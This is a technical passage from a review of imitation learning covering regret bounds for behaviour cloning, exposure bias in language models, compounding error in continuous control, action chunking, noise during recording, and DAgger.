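| Deterministic | Up to 1 per step | Separate | $T^2\log N_1/n$ |
| Random | Total at most $R$ | Shared | $R\sqrt{\log N/n}$ |
| Random | Up to 1 per step | Shared | $T\sqrt{\log N/n}$ |
| Random, but no single action changes the expected total by more than $\tilde u$ | Up to 1 per step | Shared | $\tilde u\sqrt{T\log N/n} + T\log N/n$ |

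Minimising the number of wrong predictions instead of the logarithmic loss gives a similar guarantee if the learner fits a deterministic teacher's recordings perfectly. If training stops slightly short of a perfect fit, the remaining error can be multiplied by $T$, which doesn't happen with the logarithmic loss.

### Teachers who act at random

If the teacher is deterministic, a single recorded action can rule out a candidate. But if the teacher brakes 30% of the time in some situation, it takes many recordings to rule out a candidate that brakes 35% of the time. This is why $n$ appears under a square root in the last three rows. Halving the regret takes about four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher. When every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed to keep the regret constant grows with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that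 this is unavoidable in general.

What matters more precisely is how far the teacher's random choices affect her results. Let $\sigma^2$ be the expected sum, over a run, of the squared differences between the value of the action she took and the average value of her choices in that situation. The slow part of the regret is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log N}{n}}.$$

If she passes a cup on the left or the right at random and both ways are equally good, the choice adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. Sometimes taking a wrong turning that delays her by ten minutes adds a lot. The sum can't exceed $R^2$, and if no action changes the expected total by more than $\tilde u$, it can't exceed $\tilde u^2T$, which gives the last row of the table. This version of recoverability also counts actions that are better than the teacher's usual ones.

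### What the teacher's labels can't add

If cloning already achieves linear growth, having a teacher label the learner's own attempts may help less than the older bounds suggested. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a wrong action adds only 1 to the total cost. They prove that every method, with or without such labels, has an expected regret of at least a constant times $T/n$ on this problem, even if the learner knows how its actions affect the world.

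For example, suppose one drive in $n$ takes place in snow, which lasts for the whole drive, and only one of two actions is right in snow. The wrong action adds 1 to the loss at each of the $T$ steps. There is about a 37% chance that none of the teacher's $n$ drives has snow, in which case the learner has to guess the action and is wrong half the time. Since one drive in $n$ has snow, the learner's expected loss per drive is at least about 0.37 × 0.5 × $T/n$, or $0.18\,T/n$. Having the teacher label the learner's drives doesn't help, because they are no more likely to have snow than the teacher's own.

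This limits what labels can do across all problems at once, but they can still help a great deal in particular ones. If each step has its own policy, Foster and colleagues' variant of DAgger has a regret of about $u\log N/n$, against $R\log N/n$ for cloning. They also describe a task in which one situation would reveal which policy the teacher follows, but she never visits it. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks her needs only a few attempts, but neither cloning nor DAgger would do this. The example is somewhat contrived, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that where the learner asks may matter more than the number of questions.

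### Experiments in which the horizon hardly mattered

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned trained networks using learners of the same design, so the learner could in principle represent the teacher exactly. They also made the teachers for the control tasks deterministic. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and in the Atari game BeamRider, the player shoots enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the reward so that the teacher averaged 1 at every horizon.

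With the number of recordings fixed, the regret in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as the runs got longer. Because the regret is scaled, a flat line means that the learner loses the same share of the reward at every horizon, so the unscaled loss still grows in proportion to $T$. Neither task showed quadratic growth. The paper suggests that the results in BeamRider may have improved because longer recordings contain more examples.

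In two other tasks, the regret did grow with the horizon. It rose slightly in a simple driving game with obstacles, and clearly in a text task where a small language model had to close a series of round, square and curly brackets in the correct order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's policy becoming more complicated for longer strings, which makes $\log N$ grow with $T$. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the teacher network's weights rises with the horizon, much more for brackets than for driving. The measure is only a rough stand-in for complexity, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

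They also compared held-out loss with reward during one training run in Walker2d. With the logarithmic loss, policies with a lower held-out loss earned more reward. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but very different rewards. Held-out loss can therefore be informative when the teacher is deterministic and the learner can represent the teacher's policy. These conditions are much more favourable than those in the driving example, where policies copied their own previous action.

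### When the learner can't represent the teacher

A problem is *misspecified* when the teacher's policy is not among the learner's candidates. This happens when the teacher sees more than the learner, when the learner's network is much smaller, or when the teacher has memory and the network doesn't. More recordings then can't bring the error to zero. If the best candidate still disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations she encounters, the regret of simple cloning can reach $RT\varepsilon$ even with unlimited data, which is again $T^2\varepsilon$ when there is a reward at every step. Foster and colleagues note that the logarithmic loss keeps its guarantee if some candidate is close to the teacher over whole runs by a stricter measure, which an average error rate per step doesn't establish.

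Spencer and colleagues had sorted imitation problems along these lines three years earlier. They assume unlimited data and distinguish three regimes. In the *easy* regime the problem is realizable, so cloning eventually recovers the teacher's policy. In the *hard* regime it is misspecified, and the learner reaches situations the teacher never visits. Here they consider quadratic growth inevitable unless the teacher helps again. In between is what they call the *Goldilocks* regime, where the problem is misspecified but the teacher visits everything the learner visits, if only rarely. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the teacher visit any situation. Cloning then has an extra cost of at most

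$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon).$$

With $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 5$ and $C = 20$, that is 100, a tenth of the general bound.

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a method for this middle regime that needs a simulator but no further help from the teacher. Suppose 1% of the teacher's recorded situations are half a metre off centre, while the learner spends 10% of its time there. The simplest version of ALICE gives each of those recordings ten times its usual weight, so that a learner of limited capacity concentrates on the situations it will meet when it drives. Because the right weights and the policy depend on each other, ALICE runs the current policy in the simulator, recalculates the weights, adds the new losses to the old ones and trains again. If the reweighted error is $\varepsilon$ and the error in the estimated weights is $\gamma$, the extra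 cost is at most $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$. With perfect weights ($\gamma = 0$) and the numbers above, that is 5 instead of 100, if training can reduce the reweighted error to the same 0.001.

Another version compares the situations that follow the learner's actions with those that followed the teacher's. It doesn't need a finite $C$, but the learner must be able to get back on course in a single step, whatever has happened before. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a very strong requirement. The simplest version is also limited, because weighting the recordings cannot help with a situation that was never recorded.

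Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is common in practice, but their experiments don't test this, since they report results only for cloning in the main text. With 25 recordings per task, cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the teacher's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against 4,487. It fell further behind on Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, though the scores varied widely. They conclude that these popular benchmarks are in the easy regime and can't show whether a method prevents compounding error. Foster and colleagues later found no dependence on the horizon in Walker2d, as both groups would expect.

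### Exposure bias in text generation

A language model normally learns to predict each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the correct text before it. When it writes, it predicts from its own earlier text, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. It is the same problem as covariate shift, because next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

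Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how far a trained model is from the source of the text, measured by squared Hellinger distance $D^2$. If one of the available models matches the source (the realizable case), the distance shrinks with more data, whatever the length of the text. If none does (the misspecified case), then for a text of $T$ tokens, next-token prediction can produce a model whose $D^2$ is about $T$ times that of the best available model, even with unlimited data.

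Logarithmic loss can be lower for the worse of two models. Suppose the texts are 1,000 tokens long. Model A matches the teacher except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives every correct token a tenth of its proper probability. Its average extra loss per text is 1,000 × ln 10 / 10,000 = 0.23. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an extra loss of 0.0002 per token, or 0.20 per text, so training selects B. But A's texts differ from the teacher's on only 0.01% of prompts, whereas B's small errors, if they are independent, could lower the pass rate on a quality test by about 25 percentage points.

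A different estimator avoids the problem. It compares candidate models in pairs on whole texts and limits how much any one text can count, so A's rare failures can't outweigh everything else. Its $D^2$ stays within a constant factor of the best possible at any length. But it has to search for the model that does best in its least favourable comparison, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that even for a much simplified kind of language model, no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the dependence on length. With only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor from about $T$ to $T/K$ for any fixed $K$.

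They also prove that every method that trains on a separate loss for each token has a worst-case factor that grows in proportion to $T$. This includes some methods that train on the learner's own situations, so having the model continue its own text during training isn't guaranteed to prevent the growth. The result is less alarming than it sounds, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the proof uses an example in which the best model's $D^2$ is $2^{-T}$. At 20 tokens that is about one in a million, and twenty times that is still negligible. The earlier result about next-token prediction is more worrying because it also covers errors large enough to notice.

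### Distillation, where the horizon did matter

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, ran an experiment close to the missing one. Their teachers knew the exact state of a simulated body, while the learners saw only the last three observations, which weren't always enough to work out that state. The tasks were to make a two-legged walker run, a dog walk and a humanoid walk. The horizon ranged from 50 to 450 steps, with five training runs for each task and horizon.

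Song and colleagues divided the reward by the horizon, as Foster and colleagues had in effect done, and also adjusted for how well each learner predicted the teacher's actions. This time the clones lost a larger share of the reward as the runs got longer. The increase was smaller with DAgger, and they think this is probably because the teacher could recover from the learner's mistakes. They suggest that misspecification, more than a shortage of data, may be the main reason the loss depends on the horizon.

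This fits the theory well, but the two studies aren't a controlled comparison. They used different tasks, teachers and inputs, and Song and colleagues trained with squared error. A cleaner test would change only what the learner can observe.

Choosing a different teacher can sometimes reduce the misspecification. Song and colleagues added random motor noise to the humanoid task and trained several teachers, each with a different amount of noise. Some of the teachers trained with more noise than the task took actions that were easier to predict from the observations. Their students earned substantially more reward than students of the teacher whose training noise matched the task's. The benefit disappeared when the task had no noise.

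### When interactive labels provably help

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues does not rule out that labels help when the teacher's policy is hard to represent. In their two-step example, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but her second action can correct any first one by a simple rule. Her recordings don't show the corrections a cloned policy would need, so the policy has to learn the complicated pattern, which takes a number of recordings proportional to the pattern's complexity. A learner that acts for itself can get the first step wrong and ask the teacher what to do next, so it needs only a handful of attempts, however complicated the pattern is.

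Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this idea into a general result. A teacher may have elaborate habits about which side of a cup to grip, though both sides work equally well. Copying her policy means representing those habits. Representing the value of each action takes only the fact that the two sides are equal. If $Q^*$ is that value, the regret is exactly

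$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^*_t(s,a)\Big]$$

where $d^t_\pi$ is the mix of situations the learner reaches at step $t$. This is the same step-by-step comparison that gave the bound $uT\varepsilon'$, before replacing each difference by its maximum.

The learner sees no rewards, so it doesn't know $Q^*$. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, starts from a set of candidate value functions and looks for a policy whose choices none of the candidates values much below the teacher's. It trains one step at a time, because the situations at each step depend only on the steps before it. If the true value function is among the candidates, OVI comes as close to the teacher's performance as desired, even if it can't represent her policy. They also prove that no method using recordings alone can do this in general, because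 it would need an amount of data that grows with the number of situations or the complexity of the teacher's policy.

The number of questions to the teacher needed for this guarantee grows with $T^5$ even if the total reward is capped, so a task twice as long could need 32 times as many. Halving the permitted loss could take 16 times as many. In simulated control tasks, however, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that uses only recordings after ten rounds of questions, with results averaged over 50 training runs. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's, which had a width of 64.

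*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar pattern in a planning problem with several automatic teachers. DAgger improved meaningfully on training from recordings mainly when the teacher had full information. With the two other teachers, which lacked it, the gains were only marginal. Interactive labels seem most worth collecting when the learner can't copy something about the teacher.

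### Finding out which case applies

The most direct test is to keep the number of recordings fixed, run the policy at several horizons, and plot the share of the reward it loses. A flat line means the total loss grows roughly linearly, and a rising one suggests compounding. To estimate $u$, a team can let the teacher take over after the learner's mistakes, in a simulator if necessary, and measure the total reward lost because of each mistake. The team can check for misspecification by enlarging the network and adding inputs or recordings. If the training error stays well above zero for a teacher who seems consistent, the learner probably lacks an input or the capacity it needs to imitate the teacher.

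The table below gives worst-case rates, without constants or logarithmic factors, for costs of at most 1 per step. In many tasks, errors will grow more slowly. The rates assume that each action is either right or wrong, but in continuous movement every copied action is slightly inaccurate, and errors can grow exponentially.

| Assumptions | Worst-case extra cost | What a practitioner can check |
|---|---|---|
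| Error rate $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's situations, nothing known about recovery | $T^2\varepsilon$ | Whether runs get back on course after a mistake |
| Error rate $\varepsilon'$ on the learner's own situations, each wrong action adding at most $u$ | $uT\varepsilon'$ | $\varepsilon'$, by having the teacher label some of the learner's runs; $u$, by having her take over |
| Deterministic teacher, realizable, shared parameters, $n$ recordings, logarithmic loss | $T\log N/n$ | Whether training and held-out loss approach zero as the network and the data grow |
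| The same, with a random teacher | $T\sqrt{\log N/n}$ | Whether her actions vary when a situation recurs, and whether the variation affects the result |
| Misspecified, but the teacher visits everything the learner does | The smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ for cloning; $Tu\varepsilon$ with perfect reweighting and a simulator | How many of the learner's situations have close matches in the recordings |
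| Misspecified, with situations the teacher never visits | $T^2\varepsilon$ for cloning; $uT\varepsilon'$ if labels on the learner's situations bring its error down to $\varepsilon'$ | Which failures begin in situations without a close match |

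## Continuous movement: exponential error growth, action chunks and added noise

Counting wrong actions is of little use for a robot arm. If the arm should move 20 millimetres and moves 19.9, the action counts as wrong. Nearly every action is wrong in this sense, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the quadratic bound allows the worst possible cost. For continuous movement, it matters more whether small inaccuracies fade or grow.

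### Feedback that damps errors and feedback that amplifies them

Let $x(t)$ be how far a cart on a track is from its proper place at step $t$. Each action is slightly off and pushes the cart 0.001 too far, so

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + 0.001, \qquad x(0) = 0$$

where $a$ is the share of the existing deviation that remains after one step. After 100 steps the deviation is $0.001 \times (a^{100}-1)/(a-1)$, which is about 0.01 for $a = 0.9$ and 138 for $a = 1.1$. After 200 steps it is still 0.01 with $a = 0.9$, but 1.9 million with $a = 1.1$ (a real cart would have hit the end of the track long before). More accurate predictions hardly help when $a$ is 1.1. Halving the error of 0.001 delays any large deviation by only about seven steps.

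The factor $a$ combines the physics with the policy's reaction. Suppose the cart follows $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + u(t)$, where $u$ is the action. The cart drifts back towards zero on its own, so the teacher does nothing ($u = 0$). The learner has learned a slightly wrong reaction, $u = 0.2x$, which makes $a = 1.1$. In the recordings the cart was never more than 0.001 from zero, so the learner's actions there differ from the teacher's by at most 0.0002, and the policy would look nearly perfect on held-out recordings. But when it controls the cart, it pushes the cart further from zero at every step.

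Control is *open-loop* if it ignores new observations and *closed-loop* if it responds to each one. This cart is stable under open-loop control and under the teacher's closed-loop control, but the learner's feedback makes it unstable.

### The lower bound for smooth policies

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a broad class of learners can't always avoid this kind of failure. On some tasks with stable dynamics and a smooth, deterministic teacher, any smooth, deterministic learner has an execution error that exceeds its error on the teacher's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Smooth here means that a small change in the situation changes the action only slightly and gradually.

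The claim is that there is a family of tasks such that, whatever the learner does, it fails badly on at least one of them. The dynamics in the family are smooth and deterministic, and deviations die out exponentially fast both in open loop and with the teacher in control. The learner has a limited number of recordings, doesn't know the dynamics, and can't practise or ask the teacher anything. The result depends only on the form of the policy, so changing the training method doesn't help. It also covers policies that add the same random noise in every situation.

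The cart example shows the mechanism but doesn't prove the theorem, because a learner that never reacted would handle the cart perfectly. The proof needs a task on which doing nothing also fails, so it uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and teacher. The learner can't tell from the recordings which world it is in. Each teacher stabilises her own world but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would copy neither teacher. A learner that fits the recordings therefore destabilises one of the two worlds.

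Several kinds of policy escape this construction:

- policies that are not smooth;
- policies whose action depends on more than the current situation, which includes those that execute a planned sequence of actions;
- policies whose randomness varies strongly with the situation. A *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, can behave this way.

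A policy that escapes the construction is not necessarily safe in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a wider class of smooth, random policies without memory, either the exponential growth remains or the execution error falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the recordings does.

Plain cloning also has only limited compounding error if the teacher stabilises the system and her recordings are spread widely enough around her usual path. If the recordings are not spread out and the dynamics may be unstable in open loop, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

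Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult but stable system. Errors compounded badly when cloning used squared error. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Sending no commands, or random ones, led to larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

The horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it requires a learner that can match most of the teacher's actions exactly, which isn't feasible when the actions are continuous. But their cloned Walker2d figures, which also had continuous actions, didn't lose a larger share of the reward on longer runs. Errors can grow exponentially on a system that looks benign, but nobody has shown that this is typical.

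### Why executing several actions at once can help

An *action chunk* is a sequence of future actions that a policy predicts from one observation. The *execution horizon* is the number of those actions that the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. For example, a policy might predict 15 actions and execute six. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) says that nearly every large project to train robot policies since 2023 has used chunks. This is surprising because in control engineering, observing less often usually makes control worse.

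The cart shows how it can help. In the recordings, deviations shrink by a tenth at each step. A learner that predicts a chunk from deviation $x$ will therefore plan the actions $0.2x$, $0.18x$, $0.162x$ and so on, since it expects the deviation to keep shrinking. Each push is wrong, but they get smaller while the cart's own dynamics pull it back. After $\ell$ steps the deviation is

$$0.9^{\ell-1}(0.9 + 0.2\ell)\,x.$$

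With an execution horizon of 1, this multiplies the deviation by about 13,800 over 100 steps. With a horizon of 10 the factor is 3.2, and with 20 it is 0.13. With a horizon of 13 or more, the deviation shrinks from one observation to the next, although the policy's reaction is as wrong as before.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turn this into a general guarantee. Their definition of stability compares two runs of the same system, with situations $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$:

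$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The effect of any difference, in the starting point or in an action, therefore dies out exponentially. The undisturbed cart fits this with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

Let $E_{\text{rec}}$ be the learner's squared action error, summed over a recorded run. Let $E_{\text{run}}$ be the squared gap between the learner's own run and the teacher's, also summed, with each step capped at 1. Exponential compounding means that $E_{\text{run}}$ can be $c^T$ times as large as $E_{\text{rec}}$, for some $c$ above 1. With long enough chunks,

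$$E_{\text{run}} \le K\,E_{\text{rec}}$$

where $K$ depends on how stable the system is and how sharply the policies react, but not on the horizon.

The guarantee assumes that the system is stable in open loop, that the teacher is deterministic and reacts only to the current situation, and that no policy reacts too sharply to small changes. The chunks must also be the ones the learner would produce by running a policy in an imagined system that the policy stabilises. In the cart example, this is the learner's expectation that deviations will shrink. Ordinary training does not enforce this condition, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. The chunk length required by the proof grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. This length is the number of actions executed, so a learner that predicts 20 actions but executes one is still subject to the lower bound.

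Many robot arms are open-loop stable. If the policy outputs hand positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm to them, small disturbances die out without correction from the policy. Without this stability, action chunks are dangerous. Suppose a cart follows $x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t)$ and the teacher keeps it in place with $u = -0.2x$. A disturbance at the start of a 20-step chunk grows almost sevenfold before the policy observes the cart again.

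The experiments fit this division. Zhang and colleagues tested Tool Hang, a precise robomimic task in which the policy commands the hand's position and a low-level controller moves the hand there. They trained the policy to imitate a deterministic network with access to the full state, using 100 of that network's runs. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised success, whereas predicting longer chunks made little lasting difference. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

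### Noise during recording

If chunks can't help because the open-loop system is unstable, the lower bound implies that a learner without further interaction needs different data, for example from adding noise during recording. On the original, stable cart, if the recordings stay within 0.001 of zero, the wrong reaction $0.2x$ produces errors of at most 0.0002, which training can leave uncorrected. If random pushes spread the recordings out to 0.1, the same reaction produces errors of up to 0.02. The squared error can then be 10,000 times as large, so training will correct the reaction.

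In Zhang and colleagues' method, the teacher chooses an action, the machine adds a random push when executing it, and the recording stores the action without the push. Storing the executed action would teach the learner to imitate the noise. Some runs have no added noise, because pushes in a nonlinear system make the average path drift away from the one the teacher would normally follow. A policy trained only on noisy runs can retain an error that more data won't remove.

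With half the runs clean and a noise level $\sigma$,

$$E_{\text{run}} \le K\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{mix}}$$

where $E_{\text{mix}}$ is the learner's error on the mixture of clean and noisy runs. Growth is now linear in $T$ instead of exponential, and under further conditions the factor $T$ fades as the data grow. More noise improves the bound up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is. The system no longer needs open-loop stability, but the teacher must be able to bring it back after a push. The dynamics, the teacher and the learner must all be smooth. Smoothness is demanding for manipulation, where forces jump as soon as the gripper touches something.

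Like the noise, the learner's mistakes enter the system through actions, so the noise mostly pushes the system in the directions in which those mistakes would grow fastest. It therefore doesn't have to reach every situation.

In HalfCheetah, this recipe performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that fits the noise to the learner's errors. Even with noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1, clean labels improved the policy, while noisy labels ruined it. Once there were enough noisy runs, the exact share of clean ones made little difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, at least in theory, near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated rounds of questions to the teacher. Their teachers were trained networks, which react to the noise instantly and consistently. The experiments didn't test human teachers, who may react late or tense up when their controls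 keep jerking.

### Chunks as a substitute for memory

Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why action chunks help assumes a teacher who has no memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the benefit to teachers who rely on memory, such as the driver who counts to three at a stop sign. A policy that starts a chunk just before the stop reproduces the pause without counting, as long as the chunk covers the whole pause.

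Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and completing four of seven kitchen chores. Their diffusion policies took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the execution horizon ranged from 1 to 15. They trained some policies on human demonstrations and others on runs from automatic teachers that had no hidden memory. Each dataset had at least 200 demonstrations.

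With human teachers, success was low at an execution horizon of 1, peaked at an intermediate value and then fell. With the automatic teachers, a horizon of 1 was best on all four tasks, and success declined almost steadily as the horizon grew. People differ from scripts in more than memory, so the most convincing comparison is on the table leg, where Zeng and colleagues added hidden habits to the script, such as pausing for up to 16 steps or repeating an alignment movement up to three times. Success then peaked at an intermediate horizon again. Policies that took a new observation at every step often hovered over the leg, aligning repeatedly without ever picking it up.

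They also tried to reduce compounding error directly, on the table-leg task. If it were the main reason for long execution horizons, reducing it should favour short ones. The results were as follows:

- With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless script did best with an execution horizon of 4. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the preference moved only slightly towards shorter horizons.
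- Three rounds of human-triggered takeover, with 40 corrections in each, shifted the preference slightly for the memoryless script and not noticeably for the script with hidden habits. The corrections contained the same habits, so they may have reinforced the hovering.
- Added noise raised success at some settings without a clear shift. Zeng and colleagues don't regard this as a clean test, partly because the later labels in a chunk belong to situations that the noise helped to create.

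The more direct remedy is to give the policy more past frames. On the table leg with 200 human demonstrations, policies given two frames did best with an execution horizon of 6, and those given 16 or 20 did best with 1 or 2. With 1,000 runs from the script with hidden habits, the best policy with a long context (12 to 20 frames) succeeded 93.2% of the time, and the best two-frame policy 90.6%. This gap is weak evidence for longer context, because it is only about one and a half standard errors and each figure is the best of several settings and saved versions, tested on 500 attempts. With 200 runs from the same script, policies with a long context still did poorly at horizons below 4.

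Two tasks on real robots gave the same pattern. In one, the robot tips a single pill out of a bottle, and in the other it works a paper slip into a bag barely wider than the slip. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts:

| Frames the policy sees | Pill, 2 actions executed | Pill, 4 | Pill, 8 | Slip, 2 actions executed | Slip, 4 | Slip, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
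| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The best eight-frame policy beat the best two-frame policy by three attempts on the pill and by one on the slip, which is weak evidence that long context is better overall. A much clearer result is that eight actions at a time was the best choice on both tasks with two frames but the worst with eight frames. Success probably dropped at 12 frames because longer inputs need more data. De Haan and colleagues' warning about extra inputs also applies here, since success fell substantially as the context grew in one of the two simulators used for the T-shaped block.

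### Can both accounts be right?

The Tool Hang result is a problem for Zeng and colleagues, because action chunks helped there even though the teacher had no memory and the learner saw the full state. They suggest two reasons. One is that 100 training runs were too few, which their own result with 100 demonstrations supports. The other is that the teacher succeeded only about 70% of the time, and removing her failed attempts made the remaining data look as if it came from a teacher with memory. I don't think that can be right for a deterministic teacher who sees the full state. She takes the same action in a given situation whether or not the attempt later fails, so removing failures changes which situations appear in the data but not their action labels.

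The remaining factor is the amount of data, which reconciles the two accounts. Both concern systems that tolerate open-loop execution. When data are scarce, the learner reacts inaccurately, and chunks keep its errors from compounding. With more data, its reactions improve, and the remaining reason to use chunks is the teacher's memory. Nobody has yet run Tool Hang with several hundred more demonstrations from the same teacher, which would test this directly.

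Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on the 90 tasks of Libero-90, a simulated benchmark with 50 human demonstrations per task. They compared chunked policies with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. People's actions were easier to predict from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one, which can't happen if the teacher reacts only to what she sees now. Delayed policies succeeded at least as often as chunked ones.

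This supports Zeng and colleagues' view that human demonstrations involve memory. It fits less well with their idea that chunks help by committing the robot to one plan, since a delayed policy doesn't commit to a plan. Delay can also damp errors. If the learner on the stable cart always executes the action it planned seven or more steps earlier, its wrong reaction has faded enough for the deviation to shrink.

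Lazzati and colleagues find that delay doesn't fully explain the benefit of chunks in other settings. They propose that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, because it has learned to predict each action at many different delays. Choosing the delay at random at each step performed as well as chunks in all their simulated and real tests, and training a separate policy for each delay did better than chunks in many of them.

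### Learning to recover without new labels

Action chunks and context change how a policy uses its recordings, but they don't teach it what to do after a missed grip. ALICE used a simulator to reweight existing recordings. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the learner search for its own corrections.

SAILOR starts with a cloned diffusion policy and lets it act. It uses these attempts and the original demonstrations to train a *world model*, which predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and a *reward model*, which scores how much a predicted situation resembles the teacher's rather than the learner's. When the robot acts, the cloned policy proposes eight actions. A planner tries 256 small changes to them inside the world model, keeps the best-scoring ones, and repeats this six times. The robot executes the first corrected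 action and plans again. SAILOR also periodically trains the cloned policy on the corrected actions, so that it needs less correction later.

On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with 1 to 100 demonstrations, SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy cloned from the same data. On the tasks where Jain and colleagues gave the cloned policy five to ten times as many demonstrations, its performance often levelled off, and it still succeeded less often than SAILOR. The planner's performance also didn't drop when it was given eight times as many candidates as in training, which could have led it to exploit flaws in the reward model.

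The comparison slightly favours SAILOR. The cloned policy saw two frames and executed only the first action of each plan, the combination that did badly with human teachers in Zeng and colleagues' tests. It did average in predictions from earlier observations, which Jain and colleagues say helped a lot, but they don't report the clone's results with longer execution horizons.

SAILOR needs no new labels, but it used 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice per task. At ten steps a second, 500,000 steps would be almost 14 hours of movement on a real robot, and somebody would have to reset the scene after each attempt. Practice on this scale requires either a good simulator or a task where mistakes, such as dropping things, do little harm.

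### Choosing chunk length, context and noise

No study has tested a complete procedure, but the results suggest this order:

1. Check open-loop stability. Replay one recorded sequence of commands from two slightly different starting positions, in a simulator if necessary. If the two paths converge, chunks are an option. If they separate, keep the execution horizon as short as possible and go to step 5.
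2. Train one policy that predicts about 15 actions, and test it with execution horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15. This needs no retraining. On a real robot, the shortest usable horizon also has to cover the time the policy takes to compute its next chunk.
3. If a longer horizon wins, watch the failures at the shortest one. Hovering and repeated alignment suggest that the teacher's memory is the problem. Gradual drift into unfamiliar positions suggests compounding error.
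4. For hovering, retrain with 4 and then 8 frames, and with more if the teacher's pauses are longer than that, and repeat the test of horizons each time. Stop when success begins to fall. With 100 demonstrations or fewer, a short context and a moderate chunk are probably safer. Test several saved versions of each policy as well, because on the pill task the last version of a long-context policy had a success rate up to 40% lower than an earlier one.
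5. For drift, or for an unstable system, record more runs with small pushes added to the executed actions. Store the teacher's intended action, keep about half the runs clean, and increase the pushes only while the teacher still completes the task comfortably. Pushes fit badly with long chunks and long contexts, because the later labels and the past frames both contain their effects, so train a version without the noisy runs for comparison.
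6. If the remaining failures begin in situations that no recording comes near, more tuning is unlikely to help. The learner then needs practice of the kind that SAILOR uses, or a teacher who can respond to its own attempts.

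## Having the teacher label the learner's own attempts

DAgger is the standard way to get labels for situations that no demonstration covers. The learner acts, and the teacher supplies the correct action. It works in rounds, and each round collects data from the situations the current policy reaches.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

1. In the first round the teacher does the task herself. Behaviour cloning on her recordings gives the first policy.
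2. In each later round $i$, the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$ acts. At every step the machine executes the teacher's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the current learner's action otherwise.
3. The teacher labels every situation that came up with the action she would take there, whether or not the machine executed it.
4. The new pairs join those from all earlier rounds, and the learner trains a new policy on the whole pool.
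5. After $N$ rounds, the algorithm returns whichever policy did best in validation, which need not be the last one.

Validation takes more work here than in ordinary machine learning. The aim is to choose the policy that disagrees least with the teacher in the situations the policy itself reaches, so the teacher has to label some further runs.

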